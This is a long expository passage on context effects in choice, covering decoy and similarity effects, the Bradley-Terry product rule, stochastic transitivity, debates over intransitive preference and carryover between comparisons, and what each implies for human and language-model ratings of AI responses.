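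Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also found few reliable effects in many attempts, reported in the same journal issue in 2014. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that one option dominates another, and that it can have little influence when people already have strong preferences. The first point fits their 1982 paper, which suggested that some decoys had worked less well because their inferiority was harder to spot. It is less convincing for the gambles. In a second gamble study, people rarely chose the decoy under either presentation, so they evidently saw that it was inferior, yet only the numerical version produced an effect.

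The most relevant of these studies to ratings of AI responses is probably one on orange juice. When people saw prices and numerical quality ratings, a decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. When they also saw verbal descriptions, the share rose from 14% to 26%. In a follow-up that replaced the quality ratings with verbal descriptions, the share went from 26% to 22%, showing no decoy effect. Raters of AI responses also judge quality by reading, so decoy effects might be weak even if they saw three responses at a time. But this is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested such raters. Frederick and colleagues also did not examine compromise or similarity effects, which could be stronger in text.

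### Added options and AI systems

An AI system's choice from a list can also depend on the other options in it. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had GPT-4o and four other language models rank the answers to multiple-choice questions, then removed one answer and asked again. The order of the remaining answers often changed, especially when the removed answer was the correct one. But removing an answer also moves others up the list, and the same models often reversed their preference between two answers when their order changed. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate a violation of IIA from an effect of position, and the models it tested are now two years old.

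In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju published a more careful test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model, mostly asking it to classify customers' requests. For each text, they measured the odds of the correct label, A, over the strongest wrong label, B, with and without a third label. They averaged over both orders of A and B, and compared the shifts in odds with the variation between identical calls.

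Every kind of added label shifted the odds by more than this variation. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2, up or down. A label similar to B, listed last, raised the odds of A by about 10%. This is a similarity effect, since the added label took probability mainly from B. It rules out the attraction effect that Rajput and colleagues set out to test, in which the added label would have helped B.

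The evidence for a similarity effect is less consistent for labels similar to A. Such a label had no detectable effect when it came last, and when it came first it raised the odds of A by about 10%, which is the direction of a decoy effect. The added labels were chosen for their similarity to A or B, not designed to be worse than one option on every attribute while beating the other on some. The test therefore provides less evidence about decoys in Huber and colleagues' sense than the word "attraction" suggests.

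The sharpest comparison with theory added a paraphrase of B as a third option, like "feline" beside "cat". Luce's formula predicts that the paraphrase takes probability from both A and B, reducing A from 0.66 to about 0.49. Elimination by aspects predicts that A stays at 0.66 while B and the paraphrase split the rest equally. Neither theory fits exactly. A's probability was 0.64, close to the second prediction, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the remainder.

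Two other systems help explain where the dependence comes from. One scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities, and its odds hardly changed when a label was added. The other is a language model that reads the whole list in its prompt, and its odds typically changed by a factor of two to three. Jev's odds changed by an amount in between. A reward model also scores each response separately, so its scores for two responses stay the same when a third is added, even if the third would change which of the two human raters prefer.

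Rajput and colleagues could remove Jev's dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than a direct choice among the labels. Seeing the alternatives together evidently helped the model, so satisfying IIA does not necessarily make a system a better judge.

Simulated people may be poor substitutes for human raters in tests for decoy effects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 preregistered studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among five ways in which the twins distort human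 behaviour. If that extends to choices with a decoy, a panel of twins could show no effect where human raters would show one.

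## What choices between pairs can still contradict

Pairwise choices cannot violate IIA, but they can show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The model gives each option a single score and uses it in every comparison, so the odds for different pairs are linked. Ten options form 45 pairs but have only ten scores, so the model cannot fit most conceivable patterns of choice.

### The product rule

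Suppose raters pick a over b 60% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 and 4. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of x over y are v(x)/v(y), where v(x) is the exponential of x's score. Multiplying v(a)/v(b) by v(b)/v(c) cancels v(b) and leaves v(a)/v(c). The odds of a over c must then be 6, so raters must pick a over c with probability 6/7, or about 86%. If they pick a over c only 75% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs.

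The same cancellation works for any three options:

v(x)/v(y) × v(y)/v(z) × v(z)/v(x) = 1.

Under the product rule, the pairwise odds multiplied around a cycle equal one. Suppose raters pick a over b 60% of the time, b over c 80% of the time, and a over c 75% of the time. The odds of a over b, b over c, and c over a are then 1.5, 4, and 1/3. Their product is 2, so these choices violate the rule.

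The Bradley-Terry model therefore implies the product rule, and the product rule also implies the model. Let r be any reference option, with v(r) = 1, and let v(x) be the observed odds of x over r for every other option x. Applying the product rule to x, y and r, the odds of x over y, times v(y), times 1/v(x), equal one. The odds of x over y are then v(x)/v(y), as the model requires. This proof requires every option to have some chance of winning against every other, since otherwise some odds would be zero or infinite.

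An analyst can use the same values of v in Luce's formula for larger sets, so pairwise choices extend to a Luce model on all choice sets if and only if they satisfy the product rule. Raters' actual choices from larger sets may differ from this model, as the fault-finding rater showed. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues note that, for data that include every pair and some larger sets, a Luce model exists exactly when both the product rule and IIA hold. The product rule makes the pairs consistent with one another, and IIA makes the larger sets consistent with the pairs.

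Detecting a failure takes repeated choices on each pair. With 100 choices per pair and observed shares of 60%, 80% and 75%, the logarithm of the product is 0.69 and its standard error is about 0.40. That is 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance, even though the odds are off by a factor of two. With 200 choices per pair, the same shares would give a clearly significant result.

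### How many equations the data must satisfy

Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs formed from n options has its own odds. The model has only n − 1 free numbers to fit them, because adding a constant to every score leaves the odds unchanged. The difference, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, is the number of independent equations the odds must satisfy for the model to hold.

There are more triples of options than independent equations, so some instances of the product rule follow from others. Four options have four triples but only three independent equations, and ten options have 120 triples but only 36 independent equations. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that checking the triples that contain one fixed option is enough, whichever option that is. The proof above relied on this fact when it used only triples containing r.

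Raters often don't see every pair. The number of equations is then the number of pairs they compare, minus the number of options, plus the number of separate groups the comparisons divide the options into. If raters compare a with b, b with c, and c with d, there are 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 equations, so some set of scores fits whatever they choose. Adding a comparison of d with a closes the loop and creates one equation, which requires the four odds around the loop to multiply to one.

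Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts with two responses each. It contains 1,000 pairs, 2,000 responses and 1,000 separate groups, so the count is again zero. The product rule needs three responses to the same prompt, and no prompt here has three. An analyst can fit any choice probabilities perfectly by setting each difference in scores to the log-odds for that prompt. Each prompt's scores also have a separate arbitrary constant, so the analyst can't tell from the choices whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

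A reward model trained on such data still cannot fit everything, because one network with shared parameters computes all the scores. For example, a crude reward model might score responses only by length, adding 0.01 for each word. It would predict odds of 1.65 to 1 in favour of any response 50 words longer than its rival, whatever the prompt. Raters who prefer long answers to some prompts and short answers to others would contradict this prediction. The mistake would lie in the assumption about length, and a more flexible network could correct it without changing the Bradley-Terry formula.

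### Weaker conditions on three pairs

Choices that break the product rule may still satisfy weaker consistency conditions. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, compares three versions of stochastic transitivity, the idea that preferences should carry over from one pair to the next even when choices are partly random. Suppose people choose a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires them to choose a over c at least half the time. Under the moderate version, the probability of choosing a over c must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. Under the strong version, it must be at least as large as the larger of the two, and it must exceed both if both are above one half.

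A fourth condition, the triangle inequality, comes from random utility models. These assume that each choice follows a complete ranking of the options, and that the ranking varies at random between people or from one occasion to the next. If 60% of the rankings place a above b and 80% place b above c, at least 40% must do both, and all of those place a above c. In general, the probability of choosing a over c must be at least the probability of choosing a over b plus the probability of choosing b over c, minus one.

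| Condition | Required share for a over c, given 60% for a over b and 80% for b over c |
|---|---|
| Product rule | Exactly 85.7% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | More than 80% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More than 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | More than 50% |
| Triangle inequality | At least 40% |

The product rule implies strong transitivity, which implies the moderate version, which implies the weak one. A model can satisfy strong transitivity and break the product rule only slightly. If the model converted score differences into probabilities with a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the prediction for a over c would be 86.3% instead of 85.7%, and telling the two apart would take nearly 30,000 choices on each pair. A small violation of the product rule may therefore mean only that the curve is slightly wrong, but a violation of strong transitivity rules out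 every model in which each option has one fixed score and a higher score always makes an option more likely to be chosen.

Moderate transitivity also implies the triangle inequality, but weak transitivity does not. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate the difference with two academic advisers. The first chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, in each case for two-thirds of her meetings. This violates weak transitivity, and the odds around the cycle multiply to 8. But her ranking is consistent on any one day, because she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days.

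The second adviser's choices satisfy weak transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. He picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third 70% of the time. The inequality requires the last figure to be at least 80%, so no mixture of rankings could have produced these choices.

For up to five options, the triangle inequality is the only condition that random utility places on pairwise choices. With six or more, there are further conditions, and He and Natenzon construct a six-option example that satisfies moderate transitivity but that no mixture of rankings could generate.

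The first adviser's case matters for AI rating because a dataset usually pools many raters. If a third of the raters rank three responses x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y, their pooled choices match her pattern exactly. So if pooled data violate the product rule, this does not show that any individual rater is inconsistent.

### Independence across pairs and the rectangle experiment

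In 1969, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo studied another condition that pairwise choices can violate, called independence across pairs. It requires that if x does at least as well as y against one rival, x also does at least as well as y against every other rival. The Bradley-Terry model implies this condition, because x does at least as well as y against any rival exactly when x's score is at least as high as y's. Every model in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its own score and falls with its rival's also implies it. According to He and Natenzon, Tversky and Russo proved that this class of models is equivalent to strong transitivity.

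Ordinary pairwise data can contradict independence across pairs, which concerns choices from four sets: {x, z}, {y, z}, {x, w} and {y, w}. IIA places no constraint on these choices because no two of the sets share more than one option. The two conditions are easy to confuse because both require that some third option make no difference.

Tversky and Russo tested the idea by showing pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asking which had the larger area. In one set of three, the first rectangle was slightly larger than the other two, which were equal in area. The first and second were similar in shape, and the third was different. The inmates picked the first over the second 85% of the time but picked it over the third only 67% of the time. They split evenly between the second and the third.

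If the second and third rectangles have equal scores because people choose them equally often, the Bradley-Terry model requires the first to do as well against the third as against the second. The predicted odds are 5.67 × 1, or 85%, which is 18 points above the observed figure. The observed odds multiply around the cycle to about 2.8, but the model requires 1. Fitting scores to all three pairs spreads the error among them without removing it. With the same number of trials on each pair, the best fit gives the first rectangle 78% against the second and 74% against the third, and gives the third 57% against the second.

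He and Natenzon find the same pattern in two other experiments, one where 21 students chose between gambles and one where female túngara frogs chose between recorded mating calls. In each row of the table, x, y and z are the options in order of preference, except where two are tied.

| Experiment | x over y | y over z | x over z, observed | x over z, Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
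| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Gambles | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Frog calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 90% |

All three results violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. In the gamble experiment, x was easy to compare with y because it was better on probability or prize and no worse on the other. Comparing x with z meant weighing a better chance of winning against a smaller prize. This difference does not depend on seeing all three gambles together, so it is not a decoy effect.

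### Similarity within a pair

The experiments suggest that people judge a difference in value more reliably when the two options are otherwise alike. The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, expresses this by dividing the difference in value by a distance:

p(x, {x, y}) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here u(x) is the value of x, d(x, y) measures how different x and y are, and F is an increasing curve that equals one half when the two values are equal. If F is logistic and d is the same for every pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If F is logistic but d can vary, the rectangle results imply that d was about 2.4 times as large for the differently shaped rectangles as for the similar ones.

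He and Natenzon prove that pairwise choices fit some version of this model if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. The proof that the model implies moderate transitivity is short. Suppose u(x) > u(y) > u(z). The difference in value between x and z is the sum of the differences between x and y and between y and z. Since d is a distance, d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). Dividing the total difference by the sum of these two distances gives a number between the ratios for the two pairs, so the ratio for x and z is at least the smaller of those ratios. The choice between x and z is therefore at least as decisive as the less decisive of the other two. If d did not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, the model would guarantee only weak transitivity.

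*Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) fits a more specific version to 3,744 of Tversky and Russo's trials. The rectangles came in five sizes and two shapes, one five times as tall as it was wide and the other 1.5 times. The model separates differences in area from other differences that make the comparison harder. For the same gap in area, it estimates that these other differences are about five times as large when the shapes differ (0.269) as when they match (0.053).

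This fitted model also violates independence across pairs. When a tall rectangle and a squat one have equal area, each does better than the other against a slightly smaller rival of its own shape, so neither has a single strength that applies to every opponent.

A similar problem may arise when raters compare AI responses. If two answers are identical except that one gives a wrong date, nearly all raters who notice the error will pick the other answer. They might agree much less if the answers also differed in structure and examples. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the more unanimous choice counts as evidence of a larger gap in quality, even though the error is the same. Unlike the three-option similarity effect, this effect does not require a third option.

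Leonard Savage's example of a child choosing between a bicycle and a pony makes the same point. The child can't decide, and still can't when the shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. Between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell. Strong transitivity would require the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony too.

### The dispute over intransitive choice

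Moderate utility still gives each option a fixed value, so it can't explain a person who usually picks a over b, b over c and c over a. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce such cycles in individuals using five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prizes as numbers and the chances as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize, but to pick the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

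Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and selected eight who showed signs of this pattern. These eight then chose between each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Multiplying the odds for the first four pairs gives a Bradley-Terry prediction of 99.7% for a over e. Another participant described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, and when asked, did not think it would lead to intransitive choices but was not sure.

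Tversky concluded that five of the eight participants significantly violated weak transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and only one violation remained significant after they corrected this. Regenwetter and colleagues further objected that violating weak transitivity doesn't prove that anyone's preferences were intransitive at any one moment, as the adviser with three classrooms shows. So they tested the triangle inequality instead, and again found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight participants.

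Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 datasets, 23 satisfied the triangle inequality outright and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly. They conclude that most apparent intransitivity is variation between transitive rankings.

However, the test may miss moderate violations. The choices of Tversky's first participant violated the triangle inequality in six places, by at most 0.15. With 20 choices per pair, that is only about one standard error, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the participant's preferences were transitive. In simulations, Regenwetter and colleagues' test detected 77% of violations on average, but they drew the violations at random from all possible patterns, and many would have been larger than the ones Tversky was looking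 for.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, find more support for Tversky. They summarise earlier Bayesian analyses, which compared how well competing models account for the data and gave strong evidence against weak transitivity for six of Tversky's participants and against the triangle inequality for three. In four later replications, there was strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants. Ranyard and colleagues then tested two models that allow intransitive choices. In one, people ignore differences below a threshold, as Tversky suggested. In the other, they weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize. One of these models fitted well, and better than the alternatives, for two-thirds of the participants for whom a prediction was possible.

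So a minority of people probably do choose intransitively between gambles designed to provoke it, but how common this is among raters of text is unknown. The Bradley-Terry model, which uses one fixed set of scores, fits the first participant's choices poorly whether the student had intransitive preferences or moved between several transitive rankings. The student chose each gamble about equally often overall, so the best-fitting scores are nearly equal and predict shares between about 44% and 56% for every pair. The actual shares ranged from 15% to 85%, a mismatch far too large to be chance.

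### Cycles in language models' choices

Language models also make pairwise choices that one set of scores can't explain. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair from a list of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers repeated each comparison with four versions of the prompt and in both orders.

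Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity, then compared them with simulated choices determined only by one ranking and random noise. The simulations let the probability of choosing an option be any increasing function of its advantage in strength, so a departure from the logistic curve could not explain extra violations in the real choices. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the real choices violated strong transitivity more than the simulated ones. They also departed further from the product rule. Both results held when each prompt and order was analyzed separately, so pooling across prompts or positions cannot be the sole cause.

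The excess varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, the shortfall from strong transitivity was typically about nine percentage points larger than in the simulations, but for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was only 0.02 points larger. All seven models are fairly small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. The differences between components sometimes look like persistent confusion about a fact rather than differences in values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components and 41st in the main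 one.

The same method found three components in human choices about the car dilemmas, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. Choices in the largest component tended to protect children and pregnant women, while those in the second protected law-abiding people of high status. An average over these groups would describe neither set of choices well.

Mixtures of rankings don't seem to explain every violation of strong transitivity. For Gemma 4 31B, the method found only one component on three of the four tasks, yet the model's choices violated strong transitivity on all of them. Similarity between the items in a pair could account for some of these violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated between items. He and Natenzon show that normally distributed noise of this kind is one form of moderate utility, in which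 similar items are a small distance apart because their errors largely cancel.

Chawla and colleagues describe their result as a rejection of "random utility models", but they use the term only for models with independent, identically distributed noise. In He and Natenzon's broader sense, a mixture of rankings is also a random utility model. Chawla and colleagues' proposed explanation is therefore close to the one Regenwetter and colleagues give for people's choices between gambles.

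### An option's own value and its rival's effect

A response might also look better or worse because of the response beside it, for example if the rival serves as a reference point. Pairwise choices can't separate such an effect from the response's own value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write an option's strength in a choice set as its own value plus contributions from the other options. With only x and y on offer, x has strength v(x) + e(x, y), where v(x) is now x's own value on the same scale as the scores and e(x, y) is the effect of y on x. The log-odds of x over y are then

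v(x) + e(x, y) − v(y) − e(y, x).

The data supply only the total. Suppose it is 1, so raters pick x about 73% of the time. x could be better by 1, with neither response affecting the other. The two could be equally good, with y making x look better by 1. Or y could be better by 2, with the effects favouring x by 3. More raters would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not help to choose between these explanations.

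Comparing x with other responses doesn't separate its value from the effects of its rivals either. Three responses give only three log-odds, but the formula has three values and six effects to estimate. An analyst could set every value to zero and still reproduce any pairwise data using the effects alone. A failure of the product rule doesn't show that rivals affect each other, since similarity within a pair or a mixture of rankings could also cause it.

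Satisfying the product rule doesn't show that the responses leave each other's apparent value unchanged, either. Suppose each response lowers its rival's apparent value by half of its own value, so e(x, y) is −v(y)/2. The log-odds become 1.5 × (v(x) − v(y)), which satisfies the product rule. The Bradley-Terry model would fit every pair, but its scores would overstate the differences in value by 50%.

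Zhang and colleagues note that identifying the separate terms requires extra assumptions. One could assume, for instance, that the effects on each option sum to zero across its possible rivals. Data from larger choice sets would show how a third response changes the odds between x and y, a change that IIA rules out. Such data would still not reveal x's own value, because x has no rival only when it is the sole option, and then everyone picks it.

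## Carryover from earlier comparisons

Raters usually judge many pairs in one sitting, and earlier pairs can affect how they choose between two later responses. This carryover violates the assumption that a choice depends only on the options in the current set, but it does not violate IIA. In background contrast, the best-studied form, the rate at which earlier pairs traded one attribute for another changes how raters see the trade-off in a later pair.

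### Background contrast

Simonson and Tversky asked 100 students to make five choices between personal computers that differed in memory and price. In the first three choices, the background pairs, each extra kilobyte of memory cost $4 for about half the students and $0.50 for the rest. Everyone then chose from the same two target pairs, in which an extra kilobyte cost $2.

| Choice | Dear-memory group | Cheap-memory group |
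|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 640K for $1,560 or 740K for $1,960 | 640K for $1,320 or 740K for $1,370 |
| Background 2 | 1,000K for $3,000 or 1,024K for $3,096 | 1,000K for $1,500 or 1,024K for $1,512 |
| Background 3 | 512K for $1,048 or 640K for $1,560 | 512K for $1,256 or 640K for $1,320 |
| Target 1 | 640K for $1,380 or 840K for $1,780 | The same |
| Target 2 | 960K for $2,020 or 1,024K for $2,148 | The same |
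| Average share choosing more memory from the targets | 52% | 18% |

The odds of choosing more memory were nearly five times as high after the expensive background as after the cheap one. Every choice set in the experiment had only two options, so no decoy could have caused the difference.

A second experiment used gifts of cash and coupons, each coupon good for a book or a compact disc. In the background pairs, students gave up either $15 or $5 for each extra coupon. In the target pairs the rate was $10, as in a choice between $47 with five coupons and $37 with six. After the $5 background, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% after the $15 background. The students knew that one of them, drawn at random, would receive a gift they had chosen.

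One earlier pair is enough to produce the effect. In another study of computers, 109 people first saw a pair in which extra memory was expensive, and 91% of them picked the computer with less memory. Another 111 people saw a pair in which extra memory was cheap, and 94% picked the computer with more. Both groups then chose between 640K for $1,000 and 720K for $1,200. In the first group, 62% chose the larger memory, compared with 32% in the second, so more than half of each group must have switched between less memory and more. A version with car tyres gave a similar result.

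In both single-pair studies, the target pair lay between the two background pairs, so the two groups came to it from opposite sides. People might therefore have moved away from the region they had just seen. Simonson and Tversky also ran a dental insurance study in which both background pairs offered more cover, at higher prices, than the target pair. When the upgrade in the background pair was expensive, 70% then chose the better target plan, compared with 42% when it was cheap. Moving away from the earlier region can't explain this difference, because that region was on the same side of the target pair for both groups.

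### Hotels in two cities

In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (2020), Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues repeated the test with 2,391 people in the United States and added a group that saw no earlier pair. Participants imagined a trip to Canada. Most first chose between a three-star and a four-star hotel in Toronto. In Montreal, everyone chose between a three-star hotel for $129 a night and a four-star hotel for $159.

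| Earlier pair in Toronto | Cost of the upgrade | Share choosing the $159 hotel in Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| $134 or $139 | $5 | 38.2% |
| None | – | 45.6% |
| $119 or $269 | $150 | 66.7% |

Because one group saw no earlier pair, the effect of each background can be measured separately. The $150 upgrade raised the share of people choosing the better Montreal hotel by 21 points, while the $5 upgrade lowered it by only 7. This may be partly because $5 is much closer than $150 to the $30 Montreal upgrade. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the exchange rate from that of the price level. People who had just seen a four-star hotel for $269 might have chosen one for $159 whatever the three-star hotel cost.

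The Toronto choice had less influence when the website had already ticked the hotel that most people wanted. In those groups, 45.4% chose the better Montreal hotel after the cheap upgrade and 61.0% after the expensive one, a gap of about 16 points instead of 28. Donkers and colleagues attribute this to people thinking less about a choice when they only have to accept it, and so drawing fewer conclusions from it. If they are right, a rater who skims the responses may show less background contrast than a careful one.

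### When people repeat their earlier preference

A second experiment by Donkers and colleagues produced carryover in the opposite direction. It paired the same cheap hotel upgrade, from $134 to $139, with a choice between a standard rental car for $42 a day and a luxury one for $49. When people chose the car first, 31.6% picked the luxury model. When they chose the hotel first, nearly all took the better hotel, and 45.1% then picked the luxury car.

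Donkers and colleagues attribute the rise to people learning about their own tastes. Someone who has just picked the better hotel may conclude that they like to travel in comfort. Contrast was less likely to affect choices in this experiment because an exchange rate for hotels is hard to apply to cars, and because the two upgrades cost nearly the same. So the direction of carryover can depend on how similar successive choices are.

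Evidence of consistency is easy to overstate. Among people who chose the better hotel, 47.9% then chose the luxury car, compared with only about 3% of the few who chose the cheaper hotel. Most of that gap could come from lasting differences in how much people like luxury. The comparison between 45.1% and 31.6% is more convincing because it was random who saw the hotels first.

Consistency can also leave the overall shares unchanged. In a third experiment, on sofas, 77.1% of people chose the more expensive fabric after choosing a frame, and 75.9% chose it when the fabric came first. Donkers and colleagues suggest that people who picked the more expensive frame moved towards the more expensive fabric while the others moved away from it, and that the two shifts cancelled out. The shares would also be equal if there were no carryover, so their argument depends on a third group, for whom the website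 had preselected the more expensive frame. In that group, the share choosing the more expensive fabric fell to 68.9%, although the frame choices hardly changed.

People sometimes compensate for an earlier choice, for example by economising on the car after paying for a good hotel. In the data, this balancing resembles contrast because the later choice again leans away from the earlier one, but it comes from a goal for the whole series, such as a budget. A rater of AI responses who has picked the left-hand response six times in a row might likewise feel that the right-hand one is due.

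### The two-part model

Simonson and Tversky distinguish the background context, meaning options a person has met before, from the local context, meaning the options now on offer. Their model in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) gives each a separate part in an option's value. With B for the background and S for the choice set, the value of x is

V(x) = b(x, B) + l(x, S).

The background part, b, adds up the option's attributes using weights that depend on earlier experience. The local part, l, reflects how the option compares pairwise with the others on offer. The person chooses the option with the higher total.

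When the choice set is {x, y}, the person picks x if

b(x, B) − b(y, B) + l(x, {x, y}) − l(y, {x, y}) > 0.

If the same pair appears after two different histories, the last two terms have the same values both times, so any shift in the choice must come from the first two.

In the first target pair, one computer had 200K more memory and cost $400 more. Suppose a person values each kilobyte at m dollars, where m depends on the earlier pairs, so the background parts differ by 200m − 400. Suppose also that the local comparison counts $40 against the more expensive computer, because its disadvantage in price weighs more than its advantage in memory. The person then chooses more memory if m is above 2.20. A background of cheap memory might set m at 1.50 and a background of expensive memory at 2.50, which would produce opposite choices. The local part raises the threshold from 2.00 to 2.20 for both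 histories.

The microwave-oven experiment, by contrast, kept the background fixed and varied only the choice set, so under the model, the Panasonic's gain comes from the local part.

The model covers only carryover that changes the attribute weights. It omits tiredness and the habit of pressing the same key, although either can shift a pairwise choice. The model is also deterministic as written here, so an analyst who wants choice probabilities must add random variation.

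### What carries over

Several mechanisms could link one choice to the next. They often predict different choices after the same experience, such as turning down a very expensive upgrade and then being offered a moderately priced one.

| Mechanism | What carries over | Prediction for the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the market | A belief about the normal price of an upgrade | Take the upgrade |
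| Contrast | The earlier exchange rate, as a comparison | Take the upgrade |
| Range adaptation | The spread of recent values | Take the upgrade if recent prices varied widely |
| Consistency | A view of one's own tastes | Choose the cheaper option again |
| Response repetition | The last key pressed or side chosen | Choose whatever is now on that side |
| Learning about particular options | Estimates of their value | Depends on which options the person has met |

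Simonson and Tversky point out that a shopper who has seen memory at $4 per kilobyte can reasonably infer that $2 is a good deal. The effect in the gift experiment is harder to justify as inference about the market, because seeing coupons trade for $5 doesn't help a person predict how much they will enjoy a book. Cunningham (2011), in *Comparisons and Choice*, adds that such effects persist in experiments where the earlier values are random and therefore uninformative. People may be applying a rule in the laboratory that works well in ordinary markets, so inference and contrast could be hard to separate completely.

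Contrast has two versions. In Simonson and Tversky's, people compare the current exchange rate between attributes with earlier ones. In Cunningham's, seeing larger values of an attribute makes people less sensitive to it, so an extra $400 seems smaller after high prices. Both versions fit the first computer experiment, where the expensive-memory group also saw the highest prices. Only Simonson and Tversky's version clearly predicts the result they found in the study with one earlier pair. The cheap-memory pair in that study had more memory and higher prices than the expensive-memory pair, so under Cunningham's version it should have reduced sensitivity to both attributes, which leaves the prediction unclear.

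Range adaptation means that people judge a difference relative to the spread of values they have recently seen. In the first computer experiment, background prices ran from $1,048 to $3,096 in the expensive-memory group and from $1,256 to $1,512 in the cheap-memory group, while the range of memory was the same in both. The $400 difference in the first target pair was about a fifth of the expensive-memory group's price range but larger than the cheap-memory group's entire range. Range adaptation could therefore explain the result without any comparison of exchange rates. Simonson and Tversky reject this explanation because Huber and Puto found in 1983 that changing the exchange rate affected choices, while widening the range had no significant effect. However, a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee suggests that range does matter in decoy experiments, so it may also contribute to carryover.

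*Context dependency in risky decision making* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues, 2021) reports a contrast effect in a computer game where players chose between a safe path and one with a hazard that might explode. One hazard exploded 33% of the time for everyone. A second hazard, which had no bearing on the first, exploded 20% of the time for some players and 46.7% for others. Players took the risky path past the first hazard more often when the second was the more dangerous one. The effect was about equally strong whether players had read the explosion rates or learned them by watching.

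Two theories predict this result. In range-frequency theory, how large a value seems depends on where it lies between the smallest and largest values in its context, and on its rank among them. In decision by sampling, it depends only on rank, which people work out by comparing the value with others they remember or see. Under either theory, 33% seems high next to 20% and low next to 46.7%.

Response repetition has nothing to do with the merits of an option. Wiener, Thompson and Coslett (2014), in *Continuous Carryover of Temporal Context Dissociates Response Bias from Perceptual Influence*, asked 80 people to classify sounds or flashes as short or long. Each lasted one of seven durations between 300 and 900 milliseconds. People tended to repeat their previous answer. The previous sound had the opposite effect, since a long one made the next seem shorter, but the previous flash had no significant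 effect on judgments. Because a long sound usually prompts the answer "long", these two influences can partly cancel, and an analyst who looks only at the overall link between trials could miss both. (Repeated answers don't prove that one answer caused the next. A person whose idea of "long" drifts slowly over the session would also give similar answers on neighbouring trials.)

What people learn about particular options matters when those options return. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) had 98 people learn how many points three coloured coins were worth, showing them one coin at a time. Participants then estimated each coin's value and chose between two or three coins over 24 trials. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 points, the second 5 points less, and the worst either 18 or 40.

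When the worst coin was worth 40 instead of 18, participants gave lower estimates for both of the better coins. They had not yet made any choices, so the effect must have arisen while they were learning. On average, it did not change how often they chose the best coin over the second-best. If the apparent values of both options fall by the same amount, the choice between them does not change, just as adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score does not change the choice probabilities. Some participants chose the best coin more reliably when the worst was worth 40, and others less reliably. Each person's shift was about the same whether or not the worst coin was on offer.

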